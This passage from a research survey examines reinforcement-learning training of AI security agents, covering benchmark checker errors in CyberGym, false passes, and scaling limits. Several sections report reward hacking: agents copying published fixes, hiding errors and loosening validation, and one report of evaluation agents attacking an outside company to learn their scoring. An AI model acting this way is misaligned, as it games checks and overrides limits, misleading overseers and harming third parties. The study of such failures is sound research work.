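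The test consists of 500 tasks from 290 real repositories, none of which overlap with the reinforcement learning data. The original Granite models scored near zero because they could not work in a terminal loop. SFT brought the three models to 0.108, 0.188 and 0.198, and GRPO raised them to 0.135, 0.209 and 0.223. GRPO also made the results more consistent. For the largest model, the standard deviation between evaluation runs fell from 0.0062 to 0.0022, and the gain in score is much larger than either figure.

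GRPO with the same reward improved the smallest and largest models in different ways. The smallest submitted 4.2 files per task instead of 1.3 and found more of the vulnerable files, but a slightly smaller share of its submissions were correct. The largest submitted fewer files than before, and the share that were correct rose from 24.0% to 30.3%. Vijay and colleagues suggest that only the largest model had enough capacity to check its candidates properly.

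Antares-3B matched GPT-5.5 under the same limits. The whole test cost less than $1 with Antares-3B and about $141 with GPT-5.5. Antares-3B's advantage was greatest in small repositories, where a few searches cover most of the code. GPT-5.5 did better in repositories larger than 10 megabytes, which accounted for 223 of the 500 tasks. Raising the command limit to 30 improved GPT-5.5's score slightly, but raising it to 100 lowered the score sharply because the model found more candidates than it could sort out.

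GPT-5 scored 0.048 on this test, less than half the score of the smallest Antares model. GPT-5 is unlikely to have less knowledge of software than a model with 350 million parameters, so the score probably reflects how well a model's usual behavior fits the test's procedure. Training in exactly that procedure would give Antares an advantage over any general model.

### New projects and repaired code

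Detection and localisation are useful only if they work on projects the model has never seen. Li, Zhang and colleagues kept the repositories in their main training and test sets separate, then added a test of 648 functions from another collection. On that collection, SFT raised the paired score from 9.3% to 24.8%, and GRPO raised it further to 30.2%. GRPO's gain of 5.4 points was about half its 11.4-point gain on the main test.

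On the main test, the published precision and recall imply that GRPO reduced false alarms (safe functions flagged as vulnerable) from about 44% to 29%, while the model found slightly more of the vulnerable functions. On the new collection, the share of vulnerable functions it found rose from 42.3% to 57.7%, but false alarms also rose, from about 32% to 44%. The researchers argue that GRPO did more than shift the model's threshold for calling code vulnerable. However, the rise in false alarms and the overall accuracy gain of only 1.6 points on the new collection suggest that a shift in threshold accounts for much of the change there.

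False alarms matter more in practice than on a balanced test, because most functions are safe. With 16 safe functions for every vulnerable one, only 11.4% of VulAgentRL's warnings were correct. That is about eight false alarms for each real bug, down from about 14 after SFT but still a lot of work to check.

*VULPO* includes a test on vulnerabilities patched after the training cutoffs of all the models compared. The trained model kept roughly the same position relative to the others, so it is less likely to have simply memorised known bugs. But the test has only 31 pairs, so each pair accounts for about 3 percentage points.

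Antares has not been given the corresponding test on repaired code. Its benchmark includes a phase in which the bug has been fixed and the correct response is to report nothing, but Vijay and colleagues evaluated only the phase in which every repository is vulnerable. The training repositories were also all vulnerable, and the reward discouraged the model from giving up too early. After GRPO, the share of tasks on which Antares-3B submitted no files fell from 7.5% to 4.0%. Submitting files more often raises the score when there is always a bug to find, but it would produce false alarms in a clean repository.

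### Repair and stronger models

None of these experiments trained a model to repair vulnerabilities or write secure code. Repair should in principle suit RLVR better than detection, because the checker can run both the project's tests and the original crashing input on the patched code. A reward would need both checks, because a model could stop the crash by deleting the vulnerable feature, or pass the tests by leaving the code unchanged. Repair environments are harder to build than a list of labels, for the reasons Li, Yu and Wang give.

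The closest evidence comes from ordinary programming, where GRPO also improved Xiaomi's 9-billion-parameter model, but that test didn't measure security. The paired detection tests are also relevant, because a model that can't tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version would have trouble judging its own patch. After all its training, OpenVul could tell the two apart in about one in five pairs on a single attempt.

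None of the experiments trained an already-capable model. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters, and the detection and localisation models scored below 8% before training. The comparisons with DeepSeek, Claude and GPT-5.5 therefore don't show what the same training would add to a large model.

A stronger model might get more out of a simple label, because fewer of its correct answers are lucky. *VULPO* examined 5,527 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 correctly called code vulnerable, and the published percentages imply that the model found the actual bug in about a third of them. The corresponding figure for the untrained Qwen3-4B was about one in nine. Even with DeepSeek-R1, about two-thirds of the rewards would have gone to answers that missed the bug.

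## Whether the checker measures the skill

A crash is better evidence of skill than a correct label, because the agent has to build an input that breaks the program. But a crash doesn't show which bug the agent triggered, and a large program can contain dozens. CyberGym tries to identify the bug by running each input on two builds. Much of the evidence on strong models comes from CyberGym scores, so errors in this check affect both the reported gains and the apparent ceilings.

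### Comparing two builds

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compiles each program with sanitizers, which are added checks that stop the program and print a report when it misuses memory. An input passes if it crashes the unpatched build but not the patched one. The reasoning is that the patch removes one bug, so the crash must depend on that bug. The agent can test as many inputs as it likes on the unpatched build but gets no results from the patched one.

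This reasoning holds only if the two builds differ by no other relevant fix and the patch removes the whole bug. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) describes tasks that break each condition. In HarfBuzz, a library for laying out text, the target bug was in code that reads one kind of font table. A model submitted an input that triggered a different bug, in code for another font format. The patched build also fixed that bug, so the checker accepted the input. In rawspeed, a library for decoding photographs, the patch added a missing check to only one of the two branches that needed it. The model's input crashed the vulnerable build in the expected place, but it also crashed the patched build, apparently through the other branch, so the checker rejected it.

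CyberGym reports the second problem. In its tests, 759 inputs crashed a patched build. Some of these crashes came from 18 incomplete patches, and later versions replaced the patched builds for those tasks.

Ding and Wu's November 2026 audit of all 1,507 tasks found inconsistencies in 338 of them, or 22.4%. They took the bug behind each task's original crash report as the target and checked whether the description, the patch and the two versions of the code agreed with it. A language model labelled every task twice, and experts settled the 107 cases where the two labels differed. A blind review of 90 of the other labels changed two of them.

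Ding and Wu then examined a full run in which the model GLM-5.3 passed 1,286 tasks. They counted a pass as correct if the crash matched the original in type and in the three innermost project functions on the call stack. When either differed, a language model compared the causes of the two crashes. By this method, 89 passes triggered a different bug and 10 lacked enough evidence to judge.

| Condition of the task | Tasks | Pass rate with two builds | Passes that triggered another bug | Pass rate if the right bug is required |
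|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,169 | 90.0% | 3.7% | 86.3% |
| Patched build still has a bug that fits the description | 205 | 71.7% | 12.9% | 61.5% |
| Description and patch both concern another bug | 110 | 63.6% | 40.0% | 34.5% |
| Only the description is misleading | 14 | 64.3% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Only the patch is wrong | 9 | 88.9% | 0% | 88.9% |
| All tasks | 1,507 | 85.3% | 6.9% | 78.8% |

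Repairing the faulty tasks would not fully solve the problem, because some passes triggered the wrong bug even in tasks with no inconsistency. The checker's errors mostly raise the model's score. It rejected all 149 of GLM-5.3's inputs that crashed both builds, and Ding and Wu judged that only 20 of them had triggered the right bug. Counting those 20 as successes would raise the corrected score only from 78.8% to 80.1%.

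These figures are estimates from one run of one model, and nobody has independently checked the verdicts on individual inputs. They also depend on whether the task is to trigger the bug in the written description or the one in the crash report. The agent sees only the description, so if the description is wrong, the agent can follow it and trigger a different bug from the one in the crash report. Of the 89 passes that triggered a different bug, 28 came from tasks where the description and patch both concerned a bug other than the one in the crash report, so some of those inputs may have triggered the bug described.

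Even so, the 6.6-point correction is larger than many of the differences between leading models. OpenAI's reported lead over Mythos 5 on CyberGym was under two points, and it could grow, shrink or reverse if someone checked which bugs the two models had triggered. A post by the security company depthfirst, *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, argues that the difference between 90% and 95% may mostly reflect tuning to the benchmark.

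### Matching the crash report

For training, Xiaomi instead matched the type and location of each crash to the original report, because either kind of error in the two-build check would reward or punish the wrong behaviour. *MiMo-V2.6* defines the location as the innermost function in the call stack that belongs to the project. The task description comes from the same report, so the description and the check always refer to the same bug. Xiaomi decided against a language model judge because its verdict on the same input can vary between runs.

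Matching also introduces errors. One bug can crash a program in several places and in several ways, so the checker can reject a correct input. Two different bugs can also crash the program in the same function with the same type of error, so the checker can accept an input that triggers the wrong bug. Ding and Wu's results give some idea of how often requiring a full match would reject correct inputs. Of the 1,187 passes they judged correct, 405 (34%) did not fully match the original report on error type and three functions, and were accepted only after they reviewed the cause. Xiaomi compares only one function, which should reject fewer correct inputs but treat more pairs of different bugs as the same. Its agents also know which function to aim for, so 34% is not an estimate of its error rate.

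Brumley (2026) argues in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* that pointing an agent to the vulnerable function removes much of the work of finding the bug. Because Xiaomi names the function, a gain under its check mainly reflects improvement at building an input that reaches a known place in the code.

Brumley, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also works for the security company Bugcrowd, would rather give credit for any real bug. If every crash were rewarded, though, a model could earn the full reward by finding the easiest bug every time. His solution is to let the model submit several inputs, group those that trigger the same bug, and score both how many of the program's known bugs it found and how many of its submissions were valid. A real bug that the designers did not know about also earns credit and is added to the list. Brumley reports that half of the challenges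 in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a competition between automated security systems, contained vulnerabilities that their designers had not planned.

Brumley's method still uses call stacks to decide whether two inputs trigger the same bug, so it has the same weakness as other forms of matching. He also has an interest in the matter, since he supplies AI companies with up to 10,000 training environments a month.

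### How false passes change a measured gain

Suppose a model passes 300 of 1,000 tasks before training and 450 afterwards, a gain of 15 percentage points. If 7% of the passes are false both times, which is about the rate in the audit, the model really solved 279 tasks before training and about 419 afterwards, a gain of about 14 points. The planner that Du and colleagues trained on CyberGym raised GPT-5.5's success rate by 12 points, and the same correction would reduce that gain to about 11 points.

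The distortion is much larger if training makes false passes more common. If the share of false passes in the example rose from 7% to 20%, only 360 of the 450 passes would be real, and the real gain would be about 8 points, roughly half the measured gain. If the share rose to 38%, there would be no real gain.

False shares of this size occur in practice. Of the 226 flags Mythos Preview captured in *ExploitGym*, 69 (31%) do not count towards its published score, because Wang and colleagues require the exploit to use the intended bug. In many of those cases the model still carried out an attack, but not the one the task was meant to test.

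False passes do the most damage on tasks that the model cannot solve. If 15 of 16 rollouts fail and one passes by mistake, the GRPO formula gives the false pass an advantage of +3.9 and each failure −0.26. The model learns nothing from that task except to repeat the behavior that wrongly passed. A filter that keeps only groups with mixed results, like Xiaomi's, makes this worse because it keeps a group that it would have discarded if the checker had been right.

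### Copied fixes and other shortcuts

Reward hacking develops when an agent gets a false pass, perhaps by accident at first, and training makes the behaviour that earned it more frequent. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains why coding environments are prone to this. Developers usually build a repair task by copying a project's whole repository and resetting it to a point before the bug was fixed. The fix can remain in the copy, and an agent that finds it can pass the hidden tests without working out the repair.

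Xiaomi found that its agents also looked for fixes elsewhere. Some installed a newer release of the software and read the repaired code. Others downloaded the current source or read the developers' discussion of the bug. The tests could not distinguish a copied fix from one the agent had worked out. Security training on known bugs carries a similar risk, because the reports and patches are often public.

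Before reinforcement learning, Xiaomi tried to discourage shortcuts by adding mid-training examples in which the model recognises that it is about to take one and returns to the task. It then removed later versions of the code and leftover build files from the environments, restricted network access and told the agents not to look for existing solutions. A separate agent searched the environments for remaining leaks and found many that Xiaomi had not seen in training. Xiaomi closed them and repeated the search until the agent found no more.

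During training, a grader compared the rollouts in many of the coding groups and set the reward to zero for any confirmed hack. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts, but with about 25,000 rollouts per step, that could still be several hundred hacks in a step. The figure is probably too low because it excludes hacks the grader missed, which still earned a reward. It is also little evidence about security tasks, since the grader worked on coding tasks.

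Detecting reward hacks is difficult even for strong models. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models on 517 coding sessions, about half of which contained at least one of 54 kinds of reward hack. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged each session alone and 63% when it could compare several, on a measure that penalizes both missed hacks and false alarms. The sessions were artificial, and newer models may do better. Xiaomi's grader could also compare rollouts and run its own tests, but these results are a good reason to treat its 2% as a minimum.

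Two other methods measure hacking without having to recognise it in the record of an attempt. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by cheating. This counts hacks reliably, but a model may cheat more often on an impossible task than on an ordinary one. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a flawed evaluator to supply the reward for GRPO and a stricter one to score the same programs without affecting training. The difference between the two pass rates shows how much false passes inflate the score. A developer of security training could do the same by rewarding crash matches and having experts review the cause in a sample of passes from before and after training.

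Models can take shortcuts even when no answer has leaked. In TU Wien's Linux experiment, a bonus for speed taught agents to guess before examining the machine. When Xiaomi trained without its coding grader, models increasingly hid errors and loosened validation to make their code pass the tests.

Cleaning the environments in advance therefore solves only part of the problem. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) warns that, as models improve, they may find shortcuts that developers could not easily have anticipated. According to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation attacked an outside company in July 2026, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them.

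### When a flat result is misleading

A loose checker can also hide a gain if false passes were already common before training, though it inflates the gain if training makes them more common. Suppose an attempt that should fail has a fixed chance f of passing. If the true success rate is s, the measured rate is s + (1 − s)f, so the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − f. With a yes-or-no label, where f is about one half, a true rise from 20% to 40% would appear as one from 60% to 70%. On *ExploitGym*, for example, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrinks from about tenfold to sixfold when every captured flag counts.

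A checker that wrongly rejects correct answers creates a false ceiling. The audit found 217 CyberGym tasks in which the patched build still seems to contain some or all of the target bug. Some correct inputs can still pass on these tasks, but others will crash both builds and are rejected, so the model would learn to avoid such inputs in training. A checker that accepts only one answer has a similar effect if it rejects a valid bug that its designers did not know about.

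The way a test is run can also create an apparent limit. MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 40.0% on CyberGym but 0.0% on Xiaomi's own security benchmark. The gap might be due to harder tasks, a stricter checker or an unfamiliar procedure. GPT-5.5's reported results on ExploitBench differ even more. Brumley said in his talk that the model achieved code execution on 68% of the 41 bugs, but his article of 19 May reported success on only two. Nobody has published a matched comparison that explains the difference, so the lower figure is weak evidence of a limit on what GPT-5.5 can do.

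The model itself could cause a flat result by not exploring. Braun, Jang and colleagues showed this in *Resisting RL Elicitation of Biosecurity Capabilities* by training a model to resist later GRPO. The resistance sometimes failed, and it was easy to detect in the model's written reasoning.

Public solutions to test tasks can distort the measured gain from training. Suppose a model remembers the solutions to 40 of 100 test tasks and can solve 12 of the other 60, for a score of 52%. If training doubles its successes on the unfamiliar tasks to 24, the score rises to 64%. The measured gain is 12 points, although the success rate on the tasks that require skill rose by 20 points, from 20% to 40%. Remembered solutions can also produce a false gain if training mainly makes the model better at recalling them.

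CyberGym checks for training-data contamination by comparing each model's success on bugs disclosed before and after its training data ended, and finds no significant difference for any of four models from 2025. But the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the older bugs and 5.6% of the newer ones, but there were only 142 newer bugs, and chance would produce a difference that large more than one time in ten. The newest CyberGym task dates from April 2025, so this test is impossible for models whose training data ends later. Vals AI, which evaluates AI models, instead tests them on vulnerabilities newer than CyberGym's and uses the two-build comparison only where it is valid.

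Memorized solutions may also have affected OpenAI's near-flat result with gpt-oss-120b. Blocking websites with solutions could not stop the model from recalling any it had seen in pretraining, and it would have learned little or nothing from a challenge it solved from memory every time. Brumley's remedy is to build training tasks from newly discovered bugs, which have no public solutions yet.

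## Whether more computing power moves the limit

Performance can level off during training even when the checker is error-free. A flat curve shows only that one run, with its algorithm, batch size and starting model, has stopped improving. To show that RLVR itself has reached a limit, researchers would have to vary those settings and find that every run levels off at about the same performance.

### Fitting a curve to a training run

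Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU hours on experiments of this kind. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they gave the model 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out problems and recorded the average success rate. They then fitted an S-shaped curve:

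R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the success rate after C GPU hours, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU hours. A curve fitted to the first half gave a ceiling of 64.5% for the success rate, and measurements from the second half followed the curve closely. The fit left out the first 1,500 hours, when success rises quickly and less regularly. Three repeats of a smaller run gave a margin of error of about 2 percentage points for the ceiling. The estimate depended heavily on the choice of curve. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 100% from the same data.

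For that run, C_mid was 10,909 and B was 1.70. After 50,000 hours, (10,909 / 50,000)^1.70 is about 0.075, so the model had made 1 / 1.075, or 93%, of its total gain. The formula gives 97.7% after 100,000 hours and 99.3% after 200,000. If the model had started at a success rate of 25%, it would have reached 61.7%, 63.6% and 64.2% after those three amounts of training. Doubling the compute from 50,000 to 100,000 hours would have added about 2 percentage points, and doubling it again would have added less than 1.

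The forecasts work only for runs that stay stable. A GRPO recipe modelled on DeepSeek's broke down after about 6,000 hours, as more and more rollouts hit the length limit. A curve that can only rise or level off cannot predict such a breakdown. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate fitted curves for Craftax, a game used to test reinforcement learning, but finds that the best possible result for a given amount of compute did not follow one simple law throughout training.

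The curve also describes pass@1 only, so a ceiling of 64.5% does not show that the remaining problems are out of reach.

### Which choices raise the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues ran the same recipe with different settings. The table gives the fitted values.

| Run | C_mid (GPU hours) | B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
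| Larger batch | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

A short experiment would have led to the wrong choice of batch size. Assuming both runs start at 25%, the formula predicts 53% for the standard run after 5,000 hours and only 33% for the larger-batch run. The larger-batch run takes the lead at roughly 40,000 hours. By then the standard run has almost stopped improving, and more compute would not help it. This limit comes from the batch size, not from RLVR.

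Other choices mainly changed how fast the model learned. How the researchers averaged the loss over rollouts and scaled the advantages made little difference to the final level. In an early version of the recipe, though, higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO's or GSPO's also raised it substantially. But when Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, nearly all the variants ended within 2 points of each other. Some of the low ceilings therefore came from problems that more than one change could fix.

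Using a larger model raised the ceiling more than any other change in the table, and the larger model passed the smaller one's level with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This favours the view that the starting model matters more than the last stage of training, at least for mathematics. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the final level. That result may matter more for security agents, which need many turns, and a developer who sets a tight token limit to save money may also be lowering the ceiling.

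All these ceilings apply to held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the held-out score was still rising.

### Running out of variety

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the flattening to a loss of variety in the model's attempts. The paper measures variety by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and zero when it always makes the same choice. In runs with 11 base models on mathematics and code, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

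The two quantities followed a simple relation:

R = −a × e^H + b

where R is the success rate, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. When the entropy reaches zero, R equals b − a, which is the predicted ceiling. Whatever the constants, a model whose entropy has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 has already made 84% of the gain available between 0.5 and zero. Using only the first 36 steps, Cui and colleagues predicted the scores over the next 200 with an average error of about 1 percentage point.

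Entropy falls because training usually rewards what the model already tends to do. Most successful tokens are ones the model already considered likely, and reinforcing them narrows the distribution, whereas reinforcing a rare token widens it. Sampling adds to the effect, because a method the model seldom uses is absent from most groups of rollouts, and updates from those groups can reinforce only other methods.

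Cui and colleagues accept that the ceiling Yue and colleagues described exists if entropy runs out, but they attribute it to the loss of entropy, not to reinforcement learning itself. If they are right, keeping entropy high should raise the ceiling.

The obvious remedies did not work. A direct bonus for entropy had little effect or made the output far too random at every setting but one, and that setting kept entropy stable without improving the results. A penalty for moving away from the starting model stabilised entropy but lowered performance. Two methods that act only on the tokens that reduce entropy most did better. Clip-Cov leaves a tiny random sample of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises large changes to them. The averages below cover seven mathematics benchmarks.

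| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with DAPO's looser upper clip | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

The larger model gained more, which suggests that it had more unused ability to explore. Later work is less encouraging. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), Clip-Cov slowed the loss of entropy but did not prevent every collapse. One training run did well early, then produced shorter and shorter responses. Another, without Clip-Cov, kept its entropy, but its accuracy only fluctuated. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that results worsened both when entropy collapsed and when it grew too large.

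Khatri and colleagues also question whether entropy predicts performance. Their runs with small and large batches lost entropy at nearly the same rate per step, yet the large-batch run did much better on outside tests. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that one group improved performance by deliberately reducing entropy. Low entropy can leave a run with too few new attempts to learn from, but raising it does not make those attempts useful.

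Studies also draw different conclusions about what sets the ceiling. Cui and colleagues found the same fitted relation with three algorithms that compute advantages differently, and concluded that the ceiling depends on the model and the data. Khatri and colleagues found that the loss function and the batch size move the ceiling, but that the way advantages are scaled hardly matters, which is compatible with what Cui and colleagues found.

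### Coding agents before and after training

Security agents are more like coding agents than like models that answer mathematics questions. Several reports from 2026 give coding agents' scores before and after reinforcement learning, with one attempt per task and with several.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) tested an agent on 270 held-out repair tasks. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) trained a model to repair code without tools and used a language model instead of tests to grade the repairs. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters and gave it the test results before its second attempt, so the model's two-attempt score is not an ordinary pass@2.

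| Experiment | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* | 35.2% to 43.0% | 51.1% to 60.7% (8 attempts) |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | 41.9% to 44.3% | 55.2% to 57.4% (4 attempts) |
| Liufu and colleagues, GRPO | 27.9% to 38.9% | 36.3% to 48.5% (2 attempts, with feedback) |

In all three, the gain with several attempts was about as large as the gain with one, so reinforcement learning did not narrow what these agents could do within a few attempts. But Yue and colleagues saw the base model overtake the trained one only at tens or hundreds of attempts, and nobody seems to have published a test with that many attempts for agents that work this long.

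Results on a much larger model are more relevant to already-capable models. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code once on each of 1,700 expert-built tasks. Pass@1 rose on all six outside benchmarks, including from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A strong model can therefore gain substantially from a modest number of well-made tasks. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data, so they have an interest in that conclusion. They also report that most of the original model's failures on DeepSWE were near misses, which suggests that the training mainly made it more reliable.

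Plain GRPO did less well in *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3.8-27B on long programming tasks. The table also includes the paper's own method, which resumes failed attempts partway through.

| Benchmark | Before, one attempt | Before, four attempts | After GRPO, one attempt | After SPROUT, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 62.7% | 88.2% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
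| DeepSWE | 37.2% | 71.7% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4% | 66.3% | 39.3% | 64.0% |

GRPO's losses on the last two benchmarks could be chance, since, judging by the percentages, they have only 113 and 89 tasks. But on every benchmark, the untrained model solved more tasks in four attempts than either trained model did in one. Even on DeepSWE, where training added little or nothing, the untrained model could solve many more tasks than it solved reliably, so a lack of ability does not explain the small gain.

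Few of these reports give much information about where the gain would stop. In *CodeMidas* (2026), the pass rate on validation tasks rose from 35.0% to 44.7%, and from step 40 onwards it stayed about 8 to 10 points above its starting level. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* typically stopped improving within 40 to 50 steps. In *ProRL Agent* (2026), by contrast, pass@1 on competitive programming problems rose steadily from 23% to about 42% during training, but those problems are much shorter than repository work. Khatri and colleagues' longest run lasted 7,400 steps. Steps are not equivalent across systems, but a plateau at step 40 is weak evidence about what a longer run with more tasks could achieve.

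### Too few tasks and too many hours

A security developer with plenty of processors may still run out of tasks. The standard batch in Khatri and colleagues' experiments is 48 problems per step. At that size, one pass through their mathematics problems takes about 1,080 steps, while one pass through all 898 tasks in *ExploitGym* would take 19. A run of 1,000 steps would use each *ExploitGym* task more than 50 times. The small Linux model peaked early, so such repetition may add little.

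The model would also learn nothing from many of those tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that about a third may be impossible, and no amount of compute will produce a success on those. Others stop being useful for training as the model masters them. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time, which raised the ceiling in their tests, but they had tens of thousands of other problems to use.

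Vulnerability reproduction is the exception to the shortage of training tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* notes that OSS-Fuzz, a public programme that tests open-source software for bugs, supplies tens of thousands of manually confirmed cases, more than exist for any other kind of security task. But the strongest models also have the least left to gain on this kind of task. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) reports that good tasks are scarce even in ordinary software engineering. *CodeMidas* avoids that shortage by building tasks from existing code, since an agent can be asked to rebuild any working function. Exploitation tasks are much harder to produce in bulk because each one needs a bug that someone has shown to be exploitable.

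Time is also in short supply. Each GRPO step in *SPROUT* took 3.77 hours, so 1,000 steps would take about five months. Training on exploitation would also be slow, because each step would need hundreds of hours of agent time at GPT-5.5's pace of 70 minutes per attempt.

SPROUT reduces this computation by saving the disk and the agent's context after every turn. When an attempt fails, the model reads the test results, chooses a point to return to and tries a different continuation. Suppose an agent completes the first nine-tenths of a task in 20% of attempts, and finishes the rest in 10% of those. A fresh attempt then succeeds 2% of the time, while one that resumes just before the last part succeeds 10% of the time and does only a tenth of the work. In the experiment, the time per step fell to 2.28 hours.

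This may be harder to do in security. Liu and colleagues save only the disk and forbid background processes, whereas a cyber range has several machines with services running in memory. Their method also depends on detailed feedback. When they showed GPT-5.6 Luna only whether each attempt had passed, without the test results, the share of DeepSWE tasks it solved with this method fell from 85.8% to 53.1%. A flag check gives only a pass or a fail, but a crash report gives more detail, so vulnerability reproduction would probably benefit sooner than exploitation.

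No published security study seems to fit success to training compute in this way. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve for gpt-oss-120b, but it describes repeated attempts by a finished model, not further training. Xiaomi reports a steady rise in its security score over a $2.6 million run, but that rise doesn't show where the score would level off.

Measuring such a limit on security tasks would take a lot of agent time. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve for their longest run to about 75 measurements. Sixteen attempts at every *ExploitGym* task would take nearly 17,000 hours of agent time per measurement, or about 1.3 million hours for 75 measurements. A developer could instead test 50 tasks four times each, which would take about 230 hours per measurement. But with 200 attempts, chance alone would typically move the score by about 3 points, more than the second half of Khatri and colleagues'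 longest run would have added in the worked example.
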